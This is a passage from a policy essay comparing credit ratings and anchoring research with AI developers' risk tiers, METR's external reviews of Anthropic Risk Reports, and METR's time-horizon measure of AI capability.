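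Chen and colleagues studied 57 bonds that were reclassified from junk to investment grade under Lehman's new formula. No agency had changed its rating, all the ratings were already public, and the bonds' legal status stayed the same. Yet the bonds returned 1.3% more than comparable bonds around the formula's announcement and 3.1% more by July, and trading in them doubled.

Bonds too small to qualify for the index also rose, so the rise can't be due only to funds that have to buy whatever is in the index. If the announcement had improved Fitch's reputation, so that investors learned something from its favourable grades, the shares of companies with good Fitch ratings should have reacted too, and they did not.

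Some of the bonds that gained were still classed as junk after the change. Bonds with a BB+ from both Moody's and S&P and an investment-grade rating from Fitch returned an extra 2% around the announcement. Under the new formula, they needed an upgrade from only one of the other two agencies to count as investment grade. Investors apparently paid more because other investors had become more likely to want the bonds later.

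The Lehman case doesn't fully separate coordination from rules, because many fund managers work under contracts that refer to Lehman's index grades. Those contracts are private rules, and an index provider can change their effect without any change in the law. Something similar could happen with AI if insurers, large customers or investors wrote a developer's tiers into their contracts. The developer could then change what those contracts require by redefining "Critical", even if it had never seen them.

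### How AAA mortgage securities failed

Belief, rules and coordination all supported the market for mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and divide the borrowers' payments into slices. Holders of the top slice got paid first, so they would lose money only if a great many homeowners defaulted, and the rating agencies usually graded this slice AAA. Banks also pooled lower slices from many such deals and sliced them again to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies graded much of this debt AAA too.

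The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its top grade, AAA, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. In early 2010, only six private companies in the United States held that grade. In 2006 alone, Moody's gave it to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's or its rivals later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities that had received AAA that year.

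The agencies had a strong incentive to grade generously. According to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the growth came from grading complex products like these.

The Commission found that investors relied on the agencies "often blindly". Citigroup's chief executive told it that owning billions of dollars of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". The Commission also found that some investors were obliged to use ratings or were subject to capital rules that depended on them.

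Ratings also shaped what people, including officials, expected other investors to do. In Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*, the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, acknowledges that many regulators, including the SEC, had assumed AAA securities "would remain liquid". They were assuming that other people would keep buying the securities, which the agencies had never graded. Once investors stopped trusting the rating, each had reason to expect the others not to buy.

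The Commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" and concluded that the crisis could not have happened without them. Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report* that four of the Commission's members dissented. Later research has challenged the usual account of the ratings.

*Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) calculated losses on mortgage securities through 2013. Securities first rated AAA lost an average of 2.3%, and the AAA slices of subprime deals (backed by loans to people with poor credit) did particularly well. The paper describes the misrating of AAA securities as modest. Losses across all grades came to less than $350 billion, or about 6.5% of the securities' value before the crisis, according to NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings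 in the 2008 Crisis*.

An 83% downgrade rate for AAA securities is consistent with an average loss of 2.3% because the figures measure different things. The 83% covers one bad year of issues and includes securities that were downgraded only slightly and went on to pay in full. Ospina and Uhlig's 2.3% covers many years of issues, with the later ones generally doing worse, and includes only securities backed directly by mortgages, not the CDOs built from them.

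A small average loss could still be disastrous for the firms that held these securities. The Commission reports that by one measure, some large investment banks had only $1 of capital for every $40 of assets. A 2.3% loss across all its assets would cost such a bank 92% of its capital. Prices also fell much further than the eventual losses justified, because holders needed cash and few others would buy.

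If Ospina and Uhlig are right, reliance on ratings was dangerous even where the ratings were roughly correct about repayment. Investors had based their borrowing, capital and selling plans on ratings, and many had to revise those plans at the same time when the ratings changed. More accurate ratings would have reduced this danger but not removed it.

### Attempts to end mechanical reliance

Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act. Section 939A orders federal agencies to find every regulation that relies on credit ratings, remove the references and substitute another standard of creditworthiness. That October, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published principles with the same aim. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations, and it wanted banks and investors to assess credit risk themselves,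 so that a downgrade would no longer cause everyone to sell at once.

Removing references to credit ratings from regulations does not stop private investors from using ratings. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2024) analysed the mandates that define what American and European bond funds may buy. By 2020, 94% of the American funds and 65% of the European ones used ratings in some way.

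Funds' use of credit ratings grew after the worst failure in the ratings' history and an explicit government campaign to reduce reliance on them. Baghai and colleagues report that the share of funds making no use of ratings fell by almost half after 2010 in both the United States and Europe. The 2020 figures imply that somewhat under 90% of American funds and around a third of European funds used ratings in 2010.

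These figures don't show how much managers rely on ratings in practice. A mandate that mentions ratings may still leave the manager plenty of freedom, and a manager bound by one may do careful research within its limits. The figures also don't cover banks and insurers, even though Congress was mainly addressing their regulators. Reliance might have grown even faster without the reforms.

Baghai and colleagues think that investors kept using ratings because they lacked practical alternatives. Someone who hands money to a fund manager wants to limit the manager's risks. The rule "buy nothing below BBB−" sets a limit that is easy to check, unlike "buy only bonds that you consider safe," which sets no limit. ECGI's *The Private Use of Credit Ratings* says that private use came before regulatory use and is still the most widespread.

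The same demand exists for AI. A hospital that wants to limit which models its suppliers may use, or a legislator drafting a legal duty, needs a cutoff that others can verify. Telling them not to rely on developers' tiers will do little unless someone offers them a better one.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Clark and Hadfield applied the history of rating agencies to AI in 2020, when Clark worked at OpenAI. They proposed regulatory markets, in which a government would decide what outcomes AI companies must achieve, license private regulators to ensure companies achieve them, and require each company to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, and the government would oversee them rather than every company. Rating agencies are their main example of how such an arrangement can go wrong.

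The most obvious parallel is self-interest. A bond issuer wants a high grade, and an AI developer usually has reason to want a low tier, since a higher one can mean expensive safeguards or a delayed release. Developers can resist this pressure, as OpenAI did when it put Astra in its own top tier, and a label that signals extraordinary capability may also attract customers.

Both fields also have few raters. Clark and Hadfield count ten recognised credit rating agencies, two of which dominate the market, and conclude that governments must actively protect competition. But competition may not help much when the party under review picks the reviewer, because a developer with more evaluators to choose from has more chances to find a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield cite evidence that S&P recovered from damaging errors by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Chen and colleagues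 cite a study in which the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings gradually declined after Fitch entered the market.

Clark and Hadfield propose strong public oversight, which the rating agencies never had. The SEC recognised the agencies without supervising them and shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. Courts accepted the agencies' argument that their grades were opinions protected as free speech. A 2006 law gave the SEC some powers but prohibited it from regulating how the agencies determined their ratings. Dodd-Frank created an office to review each agency every year, but Clark and Hadfield complain that the office's public reports do not name the agencies that break the rules, and that the office cannot bring enforcement cases itself.

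The most useful lesson of credit ratings for AI is that grades are hard to abandon once rules depend on them. The SEC could in theory punish a careless agency by withdrawing its recognition, but so many regulations and contracts depended on the big agencies' grades that doing so would have disrupted the whole financial system, and everyone knew it. Some AI laws already build on developers' own safety frameworks. The more duties legislators attach to one company's tiers or one evaluator's scores, the harder it will be to drop those tiers or scores if they prove unreliable.

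The comparison with credit ratings is weakest when it comes to checking the grades. Companies default often enough for researchers to tell a good rating system from a bad one. If an agency gives 1,000 bonds a grade that implies a 1% annual default rate, it should expect about 10 defaults in a year. If the true rate is ten times higher, there will be about 100.

Suppose a developer's tier implies that each of 20 AI models has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. If the tier is right and the risks are independent, the chance of a year without a catastrophe is 98%. If the true risk is ten times higher, that chance is still 82%. A year without one is likely either way, so it is almost no evidence that the tier is accurate, and we cannot wait for enough catastrophes to test it.

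This objection applies more to ratings of danger than to ratings of capability. An outside evaluator with enough access can test repeatedly whether a model can break into well-defended computers. But no record of events can yet confirm how likely that ability is to lead to a disaster.

Mortgage securities are a better comparison than corporate bonds in this respect. The agencies had a long record of corporate defaults, but their experience with the newer mortgage products was short and came mostly from years of rising house prices. Thousands of grades also depended on similar assumptions about housing, so the grades failed together when those assumptions proved wrong.

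| | Corporate bonds | Mortgage securities before 2008 | AI risk tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the grade | A rating agency | A rating agency | Often the developer |
| Who pays for the work | The issuer | The issuer | Usually the developer |
| Record to check it against | Decades of defaults | Short, mostly from a housing boom | Almost none for catastrophes |
| Other opinions available | Rival agencies and a market price | Rival agencies, using similar assumptions | A few outside evaluators, no market price |

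AI risk tiers have no market price, so errors in them are harder to notice. In Fracassi and colleagues' data, spreads eventually widened on debt that overgenerous analysts had rated, because investors with better information could profit by trading. A legislator who believes a misleading AI tier may never receive such a correction.

AI developers also often assign their own tiers, which is the other important difference from credit ratings. Moody's may have been compromised by its fees, but it was a separate company with several competitors. A developer that grades its own model also writes the scale and can revise it, which no bond issuer can do with Moody's scale. But readers can easily see that a self-assigned tier comes from an interested party, so they may discount it more than investors discounted the grades of an apparently independent agency.

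Clark and Hadfield's account of the Boeing 737 MAX is more relevant to self-grading than their account of the rating agencies. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its safety certification to a unit inside Boeing, whose staff answered to Boeing's managers. After two crashes in 2018 and 2019, reporters found that employees had identified problems with the aircraft's software but that managers had discouraged them from raising the problems. Government inspectors had warned of thin supervision in a 2015 report, where they described one official responsible for nearly 400 people doing certification work for manufacturers who had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

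*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American auditing systems, including those for aircraft, nuclear plants and financial products. Public bodies tended to do more of the work themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Advanced AI meets all three conditions, so Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests and leave more routine audits to private firms under public supervision. The study did not measure which division of work produces more accurate judgments.

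## Auditors, judges and reviewers who see a rating first

People who audit an AI developer have usually read the developer's own assessment before forming a view, and it may anchor their judgment. Researchers have tested auditors and lawyers for more than forty years, and professional training does not seem to remove the effect of an anchor, although experts may resist it better in familiar work.

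### Auditors and the client's figure

Edward Joyce and Gary Biddle published the classic auditing experiments in 1981, in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Probabilistic Inference in Auditing*. In the best known of them, they asked practising auditors to estimate how many of every 1,000 companies audited by the big accounting firms had serious fraud by top executives. Before estimating, one group said whether the number was above or below 10, and another group said whether it was above or below 200. The average estimates were about 17 in the first group and 43 in the second.

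The anchoring index is about 0.14 (using averages rather than medians), lower than the 0.36 for Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Even so, the second group thought fraud was about two and a half times as common as the first group did. The question resembles questions about AI risk because nobody knows the true rate, since fraud that auditors miss doesn't appear in the records.

Joyce and Biddle chose the anchors they gave auditors, but a working auditor gets numbers from the client. William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker studied that situation in 1982. They showed auditors a company's unaudited figures and asked them to set the range within which they would accept a figure without investigating it. The range tended to move towards the client's figures. A false figure can therefore shift the range enough to fall inside it, and the auditor then accepts it without investigating.

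James Smith and Thomas Kida reviewed this research in 1991 and concluded that experienced auditors doing familiar work often showed weaker biases than students doing abstract tasks. Judging the risk of catastrophe from a new AI model is not yet familiar work for anyone. In its policy, Anthropic describes outside review of its risk reports as an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

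### What lawyers do with a demand

There is more research on law. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. The effect, measured with Cohen's d (almost the same as Hedges' g), was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The 0.91 is probably larger because studies without a control group compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two shift judgments in opposite directions. It is also close to the 0.825 that Schley and Weingarten found for high and low anchors in general, so legal decisions don't look like an exception. Publication bias may have inflated both legal figures.

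The meta-analysis found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise, or the legal relevance of an anchor, changes the size of the effect. Some of the experiments it describes give little reason to expect expertise to help. Birte Englich and her colleagues found that participants, including professional judges, moved prison terms towards figures suggested by a prosecutor, a journalist and a computer science student. Participants also moved towards a prosecutor's demand they knew was random, so that movement was pure anchoring.

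Most demands in court contain some information, since a plaintiff who asks for more money may have suffered more. But Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein found in 1996 that a higher demand raised the award without changing how badly participants thought the plaintiff had been hurt. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues proposed in 1998 that jurors setting punitive damages largely agree on how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was and how severe the punishment should be. In their account, jurors have no natural way to turn severity into dollars, so they base their scale on any number in the case.

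Words such as "low" could anchor reviewers in a similar way. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither phrase has an agreed probability, so two reviewers who agree on the evidence could still choose different words, and they could easily accept the one the company has already chosen.

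Unlike participants in most anchoring experiments, a trial judge hears a demand from each side. In *Combined Anchoring*, Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) tested this with 475 advanced law students in Germany. The students read a file on a man who had killed his partner's lover with a bottle, then decided his prison sentence. The file included police, medical and witness reports, the closing speeches and the relevant law. The prosecution asked for either 8 years 9 months or 12 years 9 months, and the defence for either 6 years 3 months or 2 years 3 months. The researchers used three combinations of these demands and varied which side spoke first.

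Both demands influenced the sentence, and their order made no difference. The experiment therefore doesn't support legal scholars' concern that the prosecution gains an unfair advantage by speaking first. If the result carries over to AI, a developer's figure may have less influence when reviewers also see a competing one, even if they see the developer's first.

However, the results best fit the idea that each demand influenced different students. Two opposing figures can therefore produce a balanced average even though each decision depends on which figure the judge happened to follow. This matters for AI reviews because a risk report may have only one outside reviewer, or one per section.

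Imhoff and Nickolaus acknowledge that their students may have treated the demands as sensible clues rather than anchors. Their method was also more realistic than most, because they did not ask whether a demand was too high or too low before asking for a sentence. Earlier researchers had often asked judges this question, and Englich had found that leaving it out could make the effect disappear. Imhoff and Nickolaus still found that both demands mattered.

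### Judges who receive a risk score

Many American courts give judges a statistical score for the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. These scores resemble AI ratings more than a prosecutor's demand does, because their publishers present them as neutral measurements.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial and about government loans. Seeing a risk score made people's predictions more accurate, but it also changed how they used those predictions. In the release decisions, people became more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan decisions, they became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid.

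Green and Chen's result isn't anchoring in the strict sense, because the estimates of risk improved. The score seems to have made risk more prominent than the other things people were supposed to consider, such as a defendant's liberty. An AI tier could affect legislators in the same way. Even a legislator who interprets "Critical" correctly might give a model's danger more weight against its benefits because only the danger has an official label.

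In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) and found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. Both effects faded as judges returned to their old habits.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia, who receive risk scores when sentencing people for some felonies, also appeared to use the scores less over time (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*). The scores did lengthen sentences for high-scoring defendants and shorten them for low-scoring ones. But judges systematically showed leniency to young defendants, who often have high scores because young people reoffend more. Many judges consider the young less blameworthy, so this leniency was probably a disagreement about what sentences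 are for rather than a mistake about risk.

These studies suggest that officials can learn to set aside a familiar rating, at least when their job involves more than prediction. The studies don't show that the judges were wise to depart from the scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that introducing the scores reduced reoffending. AI reviewers would also have less chance to develop such habits, because Risk Reports appear only a few times a year, while a criminal judge may see hundreds of scores in that time.

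### How a Risk Report reaches its reviewers

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report, colleagues look for weaknesses in it, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The formal outside reviewers receive it within a week of that, after the company's leaders have endorsed its conclusion. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust consider the report.

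Under the policy, reviewers say whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any of its key claims, and how the company could reduce the risk further. The question about disagreement resembles the first question in a standard anchoring experiment, because reviewers have to consider whether the developer's answer is right before giving another. No question on the list calls for an independent estimate of the risk. If Mussweiler and Strack are right about anchoring, considering a claim that risk is low would bring reassuring evidence to mind first.

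Anchoring can change a verdict when the evidence falls close to a threshold. In a hypothetical case, the threshold is a twofold speed-up in AI progress, and a reviewer working from the raw data would estimate 2.1 but first reads a developer's figure of 1.7. If the reviewer moves 14% of the way to the developer's figure, in line with the auditors' estimates of fraud, the result is 2.04, which is still above the threshold. If the reviewer moves 36% of the way, as with the wheel of fortune, the result is 1.96, which is below it. Neither shift would change the verdict if the raw data pointed to a factor of 4.

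Reviewers probably can't avoid the report altogether, because they have to read its argument to check it. As other protections, the policy requires reviewers to have expertise in dangerous capabilities, understand how tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the company. These rules should make reviewers more willing to disagree openly, but they do less to prevent anchoring, which can affect even honest, independent and well-informed people.

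The company's own rating also determines whether the policy requires a review. Unless the Trust asks for one, the policy requires outside review only when a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research. If Anthropic wrongly placed a model below the threshold, it would therefore also remove the requirement for outside review. Anthropic can still invite reviewers voluntarily, and has done so several times.

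### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since a 2025 pilot, in which the company argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. The reviewers therefore knew the company's conclusion from the start.

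Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report similarly argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the report's evidence did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" and had not addressed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

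A reviewer who rejects the evidence for a claim but still accepts the claim could easily be anchored. METR's staff wrote that they would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if they had relied on the report alone. They accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. This is a convincing reason to think METR wasn't anchored, but it reached its view after reading Anthropic's, so nobody can know what it would have concluded from the tests alone.

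The reviewers also had more than the company's case. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a confidential supplement that included an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster research, and the survey questions. Any objections from an internal critic might give reviewers a second position to compare with the company's, a little like the defence's demand in a trial.

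Reviewers can also influence a company's report. METR wrote two versions of its February review, the second to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make to its report. Companies should correct their mistakes, so this is useful, but someone who reads only the corrected report and the updated review will see more agreement than there was at first.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 Risk Report led to a more serious disagreement. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the report runs to 186 pages, so few readers are likely to have checked its reasoning in detail. One of its most important claims concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a doubling could put the company past its threshold for automated research.

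*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what the public read with what METR read. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong summary of the report, notes that the company showed its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly but judged that the doubling in its policy had not occurred.

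METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Nobody can measure the speed of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, but the public wording put the company on the safer side of its own threshold. Someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. The same problem arises with A and B in the risk matrix, where a trivial difference changes the category.

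Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, interviews with researchers, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled the methods and the conclusions.

In results published on 5 November, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main statistical analysis, which used a score combining many benchmarks, gave an acceleration of about 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty,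 that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase by October.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But it judged that the August report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

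A reviewer with enough access can therefore reject a developer's conclusion, even after reading it first. The pull of the published wording was certainly not irresistible. METR does not seem to have been looking for this result either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

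However, METR's figure was very close to the estimate in the private report. METR disagreed with Anthropic much more about how to describe the acceleration, and which side of the threshold it fell on, than about its size. Learning could explain the similar figures, since two groups looking at the same data should often reach similar numbers, but so could anchoring, if a team that had expected little acceleration saw an estimate just below 2 and moved towards it. To know which it was, we would need to know what METR's staff would have estimated from the data without seeing Anthropic's figure.

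The company's policy may also have shaped the question. Anthropic chose a doubling as the threshold, and any reviewer of its report would naturally ask whether progress had doubled. Plausible answers ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR could equally have organised its findings around how fast progress would have to be before the company's safeguards became inadequate. That might have been a better question for the public, though much harder to answer. This does not make "about two" suspicious, since it is close to the result of the main analysis.

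At least one large number appears to have had little effect on METR. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and still estimated a factor of only about 2 for overall progress. The two figures measure different things, because a researcher can set up experiments much faster but still wait just as long for the results. Anchoring experiments suggest that a number measuring something different should have little influence on an estimate, and METR also had good reasons to discount this one.

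### Reviews with less access

Two weeks earlier, METR had published a very different review of the same Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the report and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers say that none of their conclusions changed during the publication process.

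Reviewers who work from a developer's report can find gaps and contradictions, but they have few facts that the developer didn't select. Under the formula for combining a prior estimate with a published one, they should rely heavily on the company's figures if they trust them, and they have little evidence that could reveal a mistake. Any anchoring would add to that justified reliance. A developer therefore has to give reviewers raw data as well as a report if it wants their agreement to be meaningful.

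The public had even less evidence to judge by in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, METR said readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

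METR's figure then became an anchor for other people. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press report, opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the wide range of uncertainty. A senator who remembers only "twice as fast" has a reasonable central estimate but doesn't know that the reviewers would have accepted a figure of 1.3.

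Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report, drew a firmer conclusion than the reviewers had. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she read the public assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. All these verdicts, from August's "not yet" onwards, are compatible with an acceleration close to 2, so they reflect how people interpreted the threshold more than any change in the evidence.

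### Larger audits and automated ones

Some researchers want to turn occasional reviews like these into a regular profession. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, calls for outside auditors with deep access to confidential information. They would verify developers' claims about safety and security and compare the companies' practices with external standards. The comparison should be less vulnerable to anchoring on the developer's rating, because the standard exists before the developer says anything about its model.

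The proposal includes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A scale like this would help readers distinguish METR's lightweight review from its November assessment. It would also create another rating that people could misread. A high assurance level would mean that the auditors had examined the model carefully, but the model could still be dangerous. The people in Switzerland who trusted AI more after learning about a label for good practice might take a high level to mean that the model was safe.

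AI systems are beginning to do some of the reviewing. In one section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own model, Claude, reviews the report's assessment of misalignment risk. Automated reviewers could read all of a long report without tiring, but they may be susceptible to anchoring too. Rickard Stureborg, Dimitris Alikaniotis and Yoshi Suhara reported in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) that when a model graded several qualities of the same text, its earlier scores influenced its later ones. They tested models that are now more than two years old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

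A language model produces each word based on the text before it, including any scores. If an automated auditor's files contain the developer's tier, the tier could affect every judgment that follows. Running the same auditor many times would not help much, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent reviewers if their errors had a correlation of 0.9.

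Anchoring is easy to measure in an automated auditor because, unlike a human reviewer, it can assess a file afresh after seeing a rating. An evaluator can give it the same file twice, once without a tier and once with a tier openly chosen at random, and compare its estimates of the danger. This doesn't require recruiting hundreds of participants, such as legislators' staff.

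## The METR time horizon as a public measure of AI progress

Among published capability scores, METR's time horizon has probably had the most influence on public debate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart of horizons to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Most benchmark scores are percentages, but a horizon is given in minutes and hours. Someone who has no idea whether 87% on a programming test is alarming may well have a view about a machine that works alone for five hours. However, as METR has often had to explain, a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours.

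### From test runs to hours

METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives very slow attempts less influence than an ordinary average would. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR has no usable measurements for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

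An AI system then tries each task six times, usually with a program scoring the results. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The number a is higher for a more capable system, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a human needs, at which the system is equally likely to succeed or fail.

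Suppose an AI system has even odds of completing a four-hour task, and each doubling of task length halves its odds. Its odds are then 1 to 2 on eight-hour tasks, a 33% chance of success, and 4 to 1 on one-hour tasks, an 80% chance. METR would report a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour from the same runs.

The curve is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but it did not have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of maths problems, calls the logistic curve a useful and robust description but adds that it is a convenience and is not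 based on a theory of how AI reasoning breaks down. A curve of a different shape ranked the models in much the same order.

### How people misread 4 hours 49 minutes

In December 2025, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest of any model it had measured. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The following month Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, listed misreadings of the measure in a post on METR's site. He stood by the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support.

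The figure of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5 is how long a person would need to do the task. The most natural misreading is that the model could work alone for that long. AI systems are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so Opus 4.5 might have finished such a task in about an hour. The misreading could easily affect judgments of danger, because a machine that acts unsupervised for hours sounds riskier than one that completes a hard programming exercise.

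The figure also doesn't mean that people could delegate any shorter task without checking the work. Kwa pointed out that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't simply publish a 99% horizon for such work, because by Kwa's estimate it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and every system's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

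Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons for software and mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight. Kwa estimated that a related model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. Even in software, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no knowledge of an existing project, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced employee's.

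Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true time horizon for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. He thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### How far a reader should have moved

The formula for weighing a published figure against one's own estimate works here if it uses logarithms, because METR's interval is much more even on a logarithmic scale than in hours. In hours, it reaches 3 below the estimate and more than 15 above it.

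Take a reader who expected 2 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.7 in natural logarithms. Such a reader is about 95% sure that the answer lies between half an hour and eight hours. With METR's figures in minutes, the calculation is:

error standard deviation = ln(1,225 / 109) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.62

weight = 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.62²) ≈ 0.56

new estimate = 2 hours × (289 / 120)^0.56 ≈ 3.3 hours

A reader who adopted 4 hours 49 minutes as their estimate would end up almost 50% too high. The extra hour and a half would be anchoring, unless the reader was less sure of the original guess than the 0.7 implies. A LessWrong post, *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, made a similar complaint about this result and suggested 190 to 210 minutes (3.2 to 3.5 hours) instead. That range is close to the reader's updated estimate partly by luck, since the 2-hour starting guess is invented.

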